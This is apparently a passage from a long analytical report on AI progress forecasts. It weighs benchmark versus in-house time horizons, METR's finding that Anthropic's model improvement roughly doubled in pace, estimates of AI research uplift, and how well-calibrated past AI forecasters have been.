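Another objection is that the ECI may not be the right measure. Converting an ECI score into a time horizon assumes that the past relationship between the two still holds for the newest models. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem: no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better.

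However, Naam's result doesn't seem to depend on the index. His comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't need the conversion, and neither does a comparison with METR's own measurement. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, its 80% horizon should be around 8 hours, which is 40 times the in-house figure of 12 minutes. Lewis's point still applies, though, because a 40-fold gap in hours doesn't mean that an AI is a fortieth as capable as the forecasters thought.

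#### Is Anthropic ahead?

Naam has detailed figures only for OpenAI and Google, so his critics suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. He complains that Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't provide the missing data, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic publishes the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, but that isn't a success rate, and Claude produced some of the ratings it is based on.

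A lead would have to be very large to explain the gap, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. It would also have to appear in real work but not on benchmarks, because Naam compared each company's in-house results with the benchmark estimates for its own models. The objection is stronger against his ratios of 133 and 177, which compare each company's agents with the best benchmark horizon of any company's model.

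Familiarity with the code could also account for part of the ratio. METR times people who have never seen the project. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know their own code and would finish three times as fast, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would take 36 minutes by METR's standard.

### A constant gap delays the date, but a widening one changes the slope

If benchmark horizons are always 33 times the in-house ones, real work follows the same trend five doublings later. The delay is 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 35 months if it doubles every seven. Many errors in the human times also shift the trend without much changing its pace. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for failed human attempts raises METR's horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes the doubling time.

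If the gap is widening, the in-house horizon has a longer doubling time, and the delay grows with every doubling. Here is how long it would take to get from 12 minutes in October 2026 to one work-month, both at 80% success:

| Doubling time of the in-house horizon | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (constant gap) | 35 | September 2029 |
| 5 months | 49 | November 2030 |
| 7 months | 68 | June 2032 |
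| 19 months | 184 | February 2042 |

Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's in-house 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. The success rates for March and October also suggest a widening gap. With METR's formula, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours over those seven months, a doubling time of 5 months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of 19 months. Both doubling times are longer than 3.6 months, but the 5-month one would put a horizon of one work-month in 2030, and the 19-month one would put it in 2042.

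The 19-month figure deserves little weight. None of the four success rates is above 46%, so the 80% horizons come from extending the curve well beyond the data. The 5-month figure is more reliable, but it still depends on researchers delegating the same kind of task in both months. The agents improved faster than that if researchers gave them vaguer work in October, and more slowly if researchers had only become better at picking suitable tasks.

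OpenAI could largely settle whether the gap is widening by testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks, including the vague ones. Until a company does that, Naam's evidence that the gap is large is much better than his evidence that it is widening. A large but constant gap counts against a forecast of 2027 but barely affects one of the early 2030s.

### Tasks that need judgment

Choosing what to study and recognizing a good result take judgment, which most time-horizon tasks hardly test. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added some tasks that do. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

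METR designs evaluations, so its staff are well placed to judge which ones are useful. An evaluation can run perfectly and still measure nothing anyone wants to know. But the designs could have improved from hopeless to nearly useful over the past year and still scored zero. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that the models fell short, but said understanding this properly would take much more work.

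Researchers at OpenAI described a similar weakness in interviews for the November report, criticizing the agents' research judgment and complaining of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. This suggests AI has some research judgment, although researchers still delegated little of it. In the September report, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

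### Why did mathematics go faster?

AI's results in mathematics look like strong evidence against this pessimism. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof alarmed many people in the industry. If AI can do that, it seems odd to doubt that it can find a better way to train a language model.

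A mathematician can succeed with a very low success rate. Suppose an AI attempts 1,000 open problems and solves 50. An employee who finished only 5% of their assignments would soon be fired, but in mathematics the failures do little harm because people can discard the failed proofs and keep the good ones.

Automatic checking also makes repeated attempts valuable. If an AI has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of proving it at least once. A proof-checking program can pick out any correct proof automatically, whereas without one, someone would have to read 22 confidently written arguments, most of them wrong.

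Even in mathematics, checking takes some work when the proofs are in ordinary prose. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. The corrections were quick because readers could check the arguments themselves. By contrast, a company that adopts a bad training method may not find out until it has finished an expensive training run.

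The comparison with mathematics has some merit because AI research is partly checkable. Researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model's score. But a computer can check a proof for very little money, whereas each check of a training method is an experiment that uses scarce chips and may give a noisy result.

A lot therefore depends on whether small experiments can show which ideas will work in large training runs. If they can, agents could try thousands of ideas and keep the best, much as they do with proofs. The scale-dependent innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* are a reason to doubt that they can, because an agent testing those innovations on a small model could easily have rejected them.

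## Does AI speeding up AI research justify a forecast faster than the trend?

A trend in AI ability already includes whatever help AI gave researchers during the period the trend covers. To justify an earlier date than the trend implies, a forecaster has to argue that AI now helps researchers more than it did then, or soon will.

It also matters whether that change happens once or keeps repeating. Say the best model is 60 or 120 points short of some goal on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and models have been gaining 15 points a year:

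| Effect of AI's help on the pace | Years to gain 60 points | Years to gain 120 points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 8 |
| Doubles it once | 2 | 4 |
| Doubles it now, and again after every 30 points | 1.5 | 1.9 |

A forecaster needs only evidence about the present to defend a single doubling, but defending repeated doublings also requires a reason why faster progress would cause still faster progress.

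### The feedback loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the way AI could speed up AI research into three stages. More capable models do more research labor. More labor adds to total research effort, which also includes the chips that run experiments. More effort then produces more capable models. Davidson asks whether this loop can speed up over time even if the company gets no more chips.

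In an example with invented numbers, a company's AIs do four times as much research labor each time its algorithms become twice as efficient. Labor and chips matter equally, so four times the labor with the same chips only doubles the research effort (√4 = 2). Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes 1.6 times as much effort as the last. Progress accelerates because the company now has twice the effort for a job 1.6 times as large, so the next doubling takes 80% (1.6/2) as long as the last.

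If the labor only doubles instead of quadrupling, effort rises by a factor of 1.41. The next doubling then takes 1.6/1.41 times as long as the last, or 13% longer, so progress slows down even though AI does more and more of the research. Weakness at any of the three stages can have this effect, so evidence that AI helps researchers doesn't by itself show that progress will keep accelerating.

### What METR found at Anthropic

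The best public evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from one company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they neither requested nor were given hands-on access to the unreleased models.

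Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. They dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let them put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

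The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With other developers' models included, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The older period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the change.

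Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion as METR's. In August its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2x, and that METR calculated 1.97x from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

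The most important number for the feedback loop is the share of the acceleration that AI caused. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. According to METR, Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

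METR's judgment still deserves some weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the team's expectations don't seem to explain its judgment. But Anthropic's staff, who could see everything, had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### Could something else have caused it?

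A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, suggests that Anthropic's recent speed-up may have come from starting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, rather than from coding agents. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it started training reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough.

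This would help explain why METR got only 1.4 with all developers included. If other companies had already sped up before October 2025, adding their models would make the earlier trend steeper and the change smaller. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it disagrees about what is keeping the pace high now, and its reasons are redacted.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways. A sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the scores well. This matters for a forecast because a jump moves the date earlier only once. METR argues against a jump with no change in slope, but not against a combination of the two. dprkay also notes that two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them called it the biggest.

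Anthropic's scores are therefore good evidence that its progress is faster than it was in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the speedup.

### How much must AI be helping?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' output by much more than two. Cotra (2026) estimates how large that multiple would have to be in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

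Researchers mostly improve algorithms, which are only one factor in effective compute. At the growth rates from Epoch AI and from Ho and colleagues, fivefold a year for training computation and sixfold for algorithms, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. Doubling that pace means two years' growth in one, or 30² = 900-fold. If training computation still grows fivefold, algorithms have to supply the other 180-fold. Since 180 is about 6^2.9, they have to improve 2.9 times as fast. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

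Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, the labor needed grows with the square of the speedup, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks the required labor uplift might be about 10 after several months, meaning each researcher would in effect get ten days' work done in a day.

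That is close to what Anthropic's employees reported. In informal Slack polls in October, conducted by emoji vote, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

The match is less impressive after allowing for METR's range. This table uses the same growth rates, assumes that AI caused 80% of the extra speed, and leaves out diminishing returns:

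| METR's estimate of the new pace | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Labor uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 1.72 | 5.6 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 2.52 | 15 |

The assumption that labor and chips matter equally is just as important. If Cotra's square root is right, multiplying the pace by 2.5 takes about 6 times the labor. It takes 21 times the labor if labor's exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and less than 4 times if the exponent is 0.7. The requirement is also lower if Kaplan is right that algorithms have dominated recent progress. If algorithms supplied 80% of past growth on a logarithmic scale, they would have to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall pace, which takes about 5 times the labor under the square root.

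### The forecasts of November 10

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. Adding 80% of the extra speed to the old pace gives about 1.7 times the old pace, which they treat as the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that this acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027, and they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

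They used several methods to date Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend research taste in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
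| Use Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | During 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The straight-line forecast assumes only that the recent pace continues, not that AI will speed up research any further. A forecaster who doubts the whole feedback loop can therefore still get a date in 2027, if they accept the group's estimates of AI's present research taste and of the level required. Those estimates are hard to check. METR found that AI can't yet produce major advances in the core of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life".

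The February 2027 date comes from the simulation that replaced the original *AI 2027* models. The group kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, then took their median. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining runs.

Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but this filter treats 1.7 as a known fact, although the model had given a result that high less than a 4% chance. Such an unlikely result is a reason to consider that the measurement is wrong. It could easily be too high, since METR's own alternatives go down to 1.1. A forecaster who allows for this should give a date between the August and November forecasts.

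Most of the methods also share their evidence. The employees' self-reports, the automation graph and the AECI scores all come from Anthropic, so if Anthropic's figures are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong together. The forecasters had already seen METR's result when they chose the methods.

### Would Anthropic rather lose 98% of its researchers?

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but by November 22 was less comfortable with that position and argued that people were changing their forecasts too quickly.

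One objection is that Anthropic may have sped up by running more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. Under Cotra's formula, progress 2.5 times as fast requires the product of labor and experiment compute to be 6.25 times its trend level. If experiment compute is twice its trend level, the required labor uplift falls from 6.25 to about 3.1. Tadepalli cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

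The company also had a good reason to give its researchers more chips, since extra chips are more useful when researchers get more done. Anthropic's training runs were small for its budget, so it had plenty of money for experiments. Whether it spent more than the old trend would predict isn't public.

AI could still be an indirect cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. But the cause matters for the forecast, because a company that goes from using 30% of its chips for experiments to 60% gets a doubling it can't repeat. After that, experiments can grow only as fast as its supply of chips.

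Tadepalli also doubts that employees are 12, or even 7, times as productive. Greenblatt defines this kind of uplift in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. An uplift of 4 means that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having everyone work four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

Tadepalli assumes that making a team four times as large helps as much as making it work twice as fast, which is sensible because people in a larger team duplicate work and have to coordinate. Working 7 times as fast is then worth having 7² = 49 times as many people. So a company with an uplift of 7 should rather lose 98% of its researchers than lose its AI. By a similar calculation, it should also rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than lose its AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would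 disagree with both statements.

OpenAI asked its researchers almost exactly this. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Keeping 60% of the staff gives a factor of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3, and the compute answer gives about the same. At that level, AI would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%, though Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

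This is a much better question than asking people how many times faster they feel. But it compares the latest AI with GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. It also covers a different company. People may be reluctant to say they would swap two in five of their colleagues for a better model.

An experiment published a week later suggests that newer models can make a larger difference, at least on one task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up by a factor of 1.8. Because both groups had AI, the speed-up over working without it would presumably be larger. However, AI does best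 at clear, measurable tasks like this one, so 1.8 is probably too high for research as a whole.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which many people thought was too far behind in internal models to catch up. Its new Gemini models now do very well on benchmarks. If better internal AI were the main source of progress, catching up should have been difficult. This is only modest evidence against that view, because Google has enormous computing resources and its unreleased models could still be behind.

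### Self-reports and stopwatches

METR has compared how much time people think AI saves them with how much it actually saves. In early 2025 it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks on their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. On average, the developers thought AI had saved them around 20% of their time, so they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

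METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer models, which were much stronger than those of early 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. The range of 1.04 to 1.2 that Kokotajlo used as a low estimate of coding uplift comes from these results.

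METR considers the speed-up measurements unreliable, partly because some keen users of AI refused to take part. In addition, between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. AI helps most on the tasks that were held back, so the measured speed-up was probably too low.

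In a survey of 349 technical workers in the spring of 2026, METR asked separately about speed and value. The median worker reported doing tasks 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but the dashboard may add little value if they wouldn't have bothered to build it without AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

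Counting output has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributes, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR (2026) used data on code output to estimate in July that researchers' uplift was more than 2, but warned that AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that nobody would have thought worth writing before.

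| Measure of AI's help | Factor |
|---|---|
| Timed tasks, early 2025 | 0.84 |
| Timed tasks, second study | 1.04 to 1.22 |
| Technical workers' reported value, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Technical workers' reported speed, early 2026 | 3 |
| Code per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Anthropic employees' reported speed, October 2026 | 12 |

Better models explain some of the increase in the figures down the table, and Anthropic's staff use AI more heavily than most people. But in the spring survey, the same people on the same date gave answers about speed and value that differed by a factor of 1.5 to 2. A large figure can also be reported honestly and still mislead. In Tadepalli's own example, AI helped cut a week's work on the METR explainer to eight hours, a speed-up of 5, but that was one burst of work and not a typical month.

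A forecaster should therefore not use 12 in a model as a measurement of labor uplift. A figure between 2 and 5 seems more reasonable for Anthropic in late 2026, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. In the table of Cotra's calculation, that range corresponds to progress between 1.3 and 1.8 times the old pace, before allowing for diminishing returns or extra experiments.

### Will progress keep accelerating?

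After METR's results, the step in the loop from better models to more research labor looks much stronger to Davidson, because labor seems to have grown a lot over only about two years' worth of ECI progress. The step from effort to better models looks a bit stronger to him.

The step from labor to total effort has changed least. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the view that extra labor barely helps. This evidence doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also be useful only in larger training runs, and extra labor can't find those without more chips. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

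Davidson points out that anyone who doubts that AI has greatly increased research labor needs another explanation for the faster progress. Either effort produces more progress than they used to think, or another input grew, such as staff or experiment compute. Tadepalli thinks it was experiment compute. Davidson thinks the evidence that progress is accelerating is real but inconclusive, and is less convinced by it than Lifland and colleagues are.

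Even if AI research accelerates, TED-AI must also do nearly every other kind of mental work. Tadepalli objects that METR studied only progress in AI research, so its report can't show whether superhuman AI researchers would quickly master law or management. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that Superhuman AI Researcher arrives early enough in 2027 for TED-AI to follow by December if nothing else gets in the way. If they also see a 50% chance that collecting data from other fields would still delay TED-AI past December, they should put TED-AI before 2028 at 30%. METR's report is a reason to raise the 60% but not to change the 50%.

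## How overconfident have AI forecasters been, and in which direction?

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they call 70% likely do happen. The Brier score grades a single forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 90%, the score is:

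- (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens
- (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% every time and is right seven times out of ten averages 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and always says 50%.

People often confuse a date that is too early with a distribution that is too narrow. Suppose AI reaches some milestone in 2032. One forecaster had a median of 2028 and put 80% of the probability between 2026 and 2045. The median was too early, but 2032 is well within the range. Another had a median of 2050 and put 80% between 2040 and 2070, a range that excludes 2032. The second forecaster was the overconfident one, even though expecting slower progress sounds more cautious.

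### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for people to grade it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). The scenario reaches full coding automation around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months would take 32, which moves the date to late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved it to mid-2028, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

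The 65% is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and only reached 74.5%. The figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Using 84% instead of 58% moves the simple date for coding automation from April 2028 to May 2027.

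The blog Second Thoughts objected that the measure closest to the scenario's main argument, how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of its predicted value. The 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. This is a good criticism, because the scenario could predict data center construction correctly and still be wrong about AI automating research. Part of the shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began.

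By July, preliminary results had raised the grade to 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at roughly 70% to 90%. They had dropped some old predictions by then, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. But some of the improvement was real. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The biggest numerical miss in August was public concern about AI, which hadn't risen in the survey the forecasters had chosen to track. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that.

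The scenario's authors gave all these grades themselves, but they don't seem to have been generous. An outside review from the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. Progress had therefore covered five months of the scenario in six months, which is 83% of its pace, although these were the easiest predictions to check.

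The launch announcement for *AI 2027* suggested that the scenario was an 80th-percentile fast case. If so, actual progress should be slower than the scenario four times out of five, and slower progress doesn't show that its forecasters were overconfident.

Company leaders have made bolder predictions with fewer qualifications. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses:

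- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's, from 2016, that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them

The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, so its success rate of one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right. Its anonymous editors use AI models to check the verdicts, and some of the questions are vague. Todd's milder assessment is that someone who expected whatever company leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen would have done pretty well.

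We can't calculate a Brier score for these predictions because they came without probabilities. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 has the same problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* predicts that the forecast will be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027, but notes that the probability Anthropic meant isn't obvious. Anthropic's phrase "we expect" sounds like more than 50%. If the company meant 30%, a miss would be fairly weak evidence against its judgment.

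Independent researchers also overestimated progress in early 2025. ryan_greenblatt thought AI could plausibly reach an eight-hour time horizon by that August, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. The best model in August, GPT-5, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

### Forecasts that fell behind

The largest set of graded forecasts has mostly the opposite error. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve:

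| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' figures imply at most a 2.3% chance that all four outcomes would happen, because that was the chance they gave the least likely one. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000, but they were correlated, since better language models helped with every one. So the superforecasters were either quite unlucky or much too sure that progress would be slow. Bad luck is a more plausible explanation for the experts, whose figures allow a chance of up to 8.6%.

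The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So a general tendency to expect slow technological change can't explain their mistakes about AI.

The institute's newer surveys show the same pattern. In spring 2026, its panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

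The median expert on that panel also gave even odds of AI reaching an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds by 2028. GPT-6 Astra may already have reached that, since its 80% horizon is probably around eight hours. The panel's AGI forecasts were much later. The experts' median was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

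Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved math problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one such problem in September 2026. According to the news site Aigazine, the institute's expert panel had given AI a 20% chance of solving such a problem, or helping significantly, by 2030. Todd, who otherwise predicted faster progress than most forecasters, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

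Todd thinks many forecasts from early 2025 were too slow because nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible at the time, but the new trend continued. A forecaster who thinks either trend might continue should still give a range wide enough to include both, because a narrow range around the midpoint includes neither.

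People who expected fast progress did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
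| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

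The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. But they underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected public concern to grow far more than it did.

They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from the 30% forecast, which was low because many respondents doubted that AI could give novices much help.

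Recent forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress, but earlier ones didn't clearly have that bias. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that people expected faster progress than occurred. A forecaster who now predicts faster progress on every question because recent forecasts were too slow is assuming that the latest error will repeat.

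### Two surprises in 2026

By March, Cotra thought the January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 was far too low, but November's figure of roughly 40 hours is only at that forecast's 80th percentile. A calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high about one time in five, so this result doesn't show that the distribution was overconfident.

The AI Futures Project was more surprised. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the group's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November from METR's study of Anthropic. If their inference is right, this was a miss that a calibrated forecaster would make at most once in 25 forecasts.

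The forecasters had become more confident just before this happened. In August, Kokotajlo narrowed his forecast slightly because three methods had agreed. Lifland and Halstead allowed for unknown mistakes in the model, but mainly by moving their dates later. Halstead, for instance, cut the chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. The surprise pointed to earlier dates instead. When a model may be wrong in unknown ways, a forecaster should usually widen the distribution on both sides. Lifland adjusted in one direction because the previous model's errors had made its dates too early, but that is only one case.

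### The changing medians

The AI Futures Project has published more revisions than almost anyone. Its medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) moved later throughout 2025 and then earlier:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
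| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

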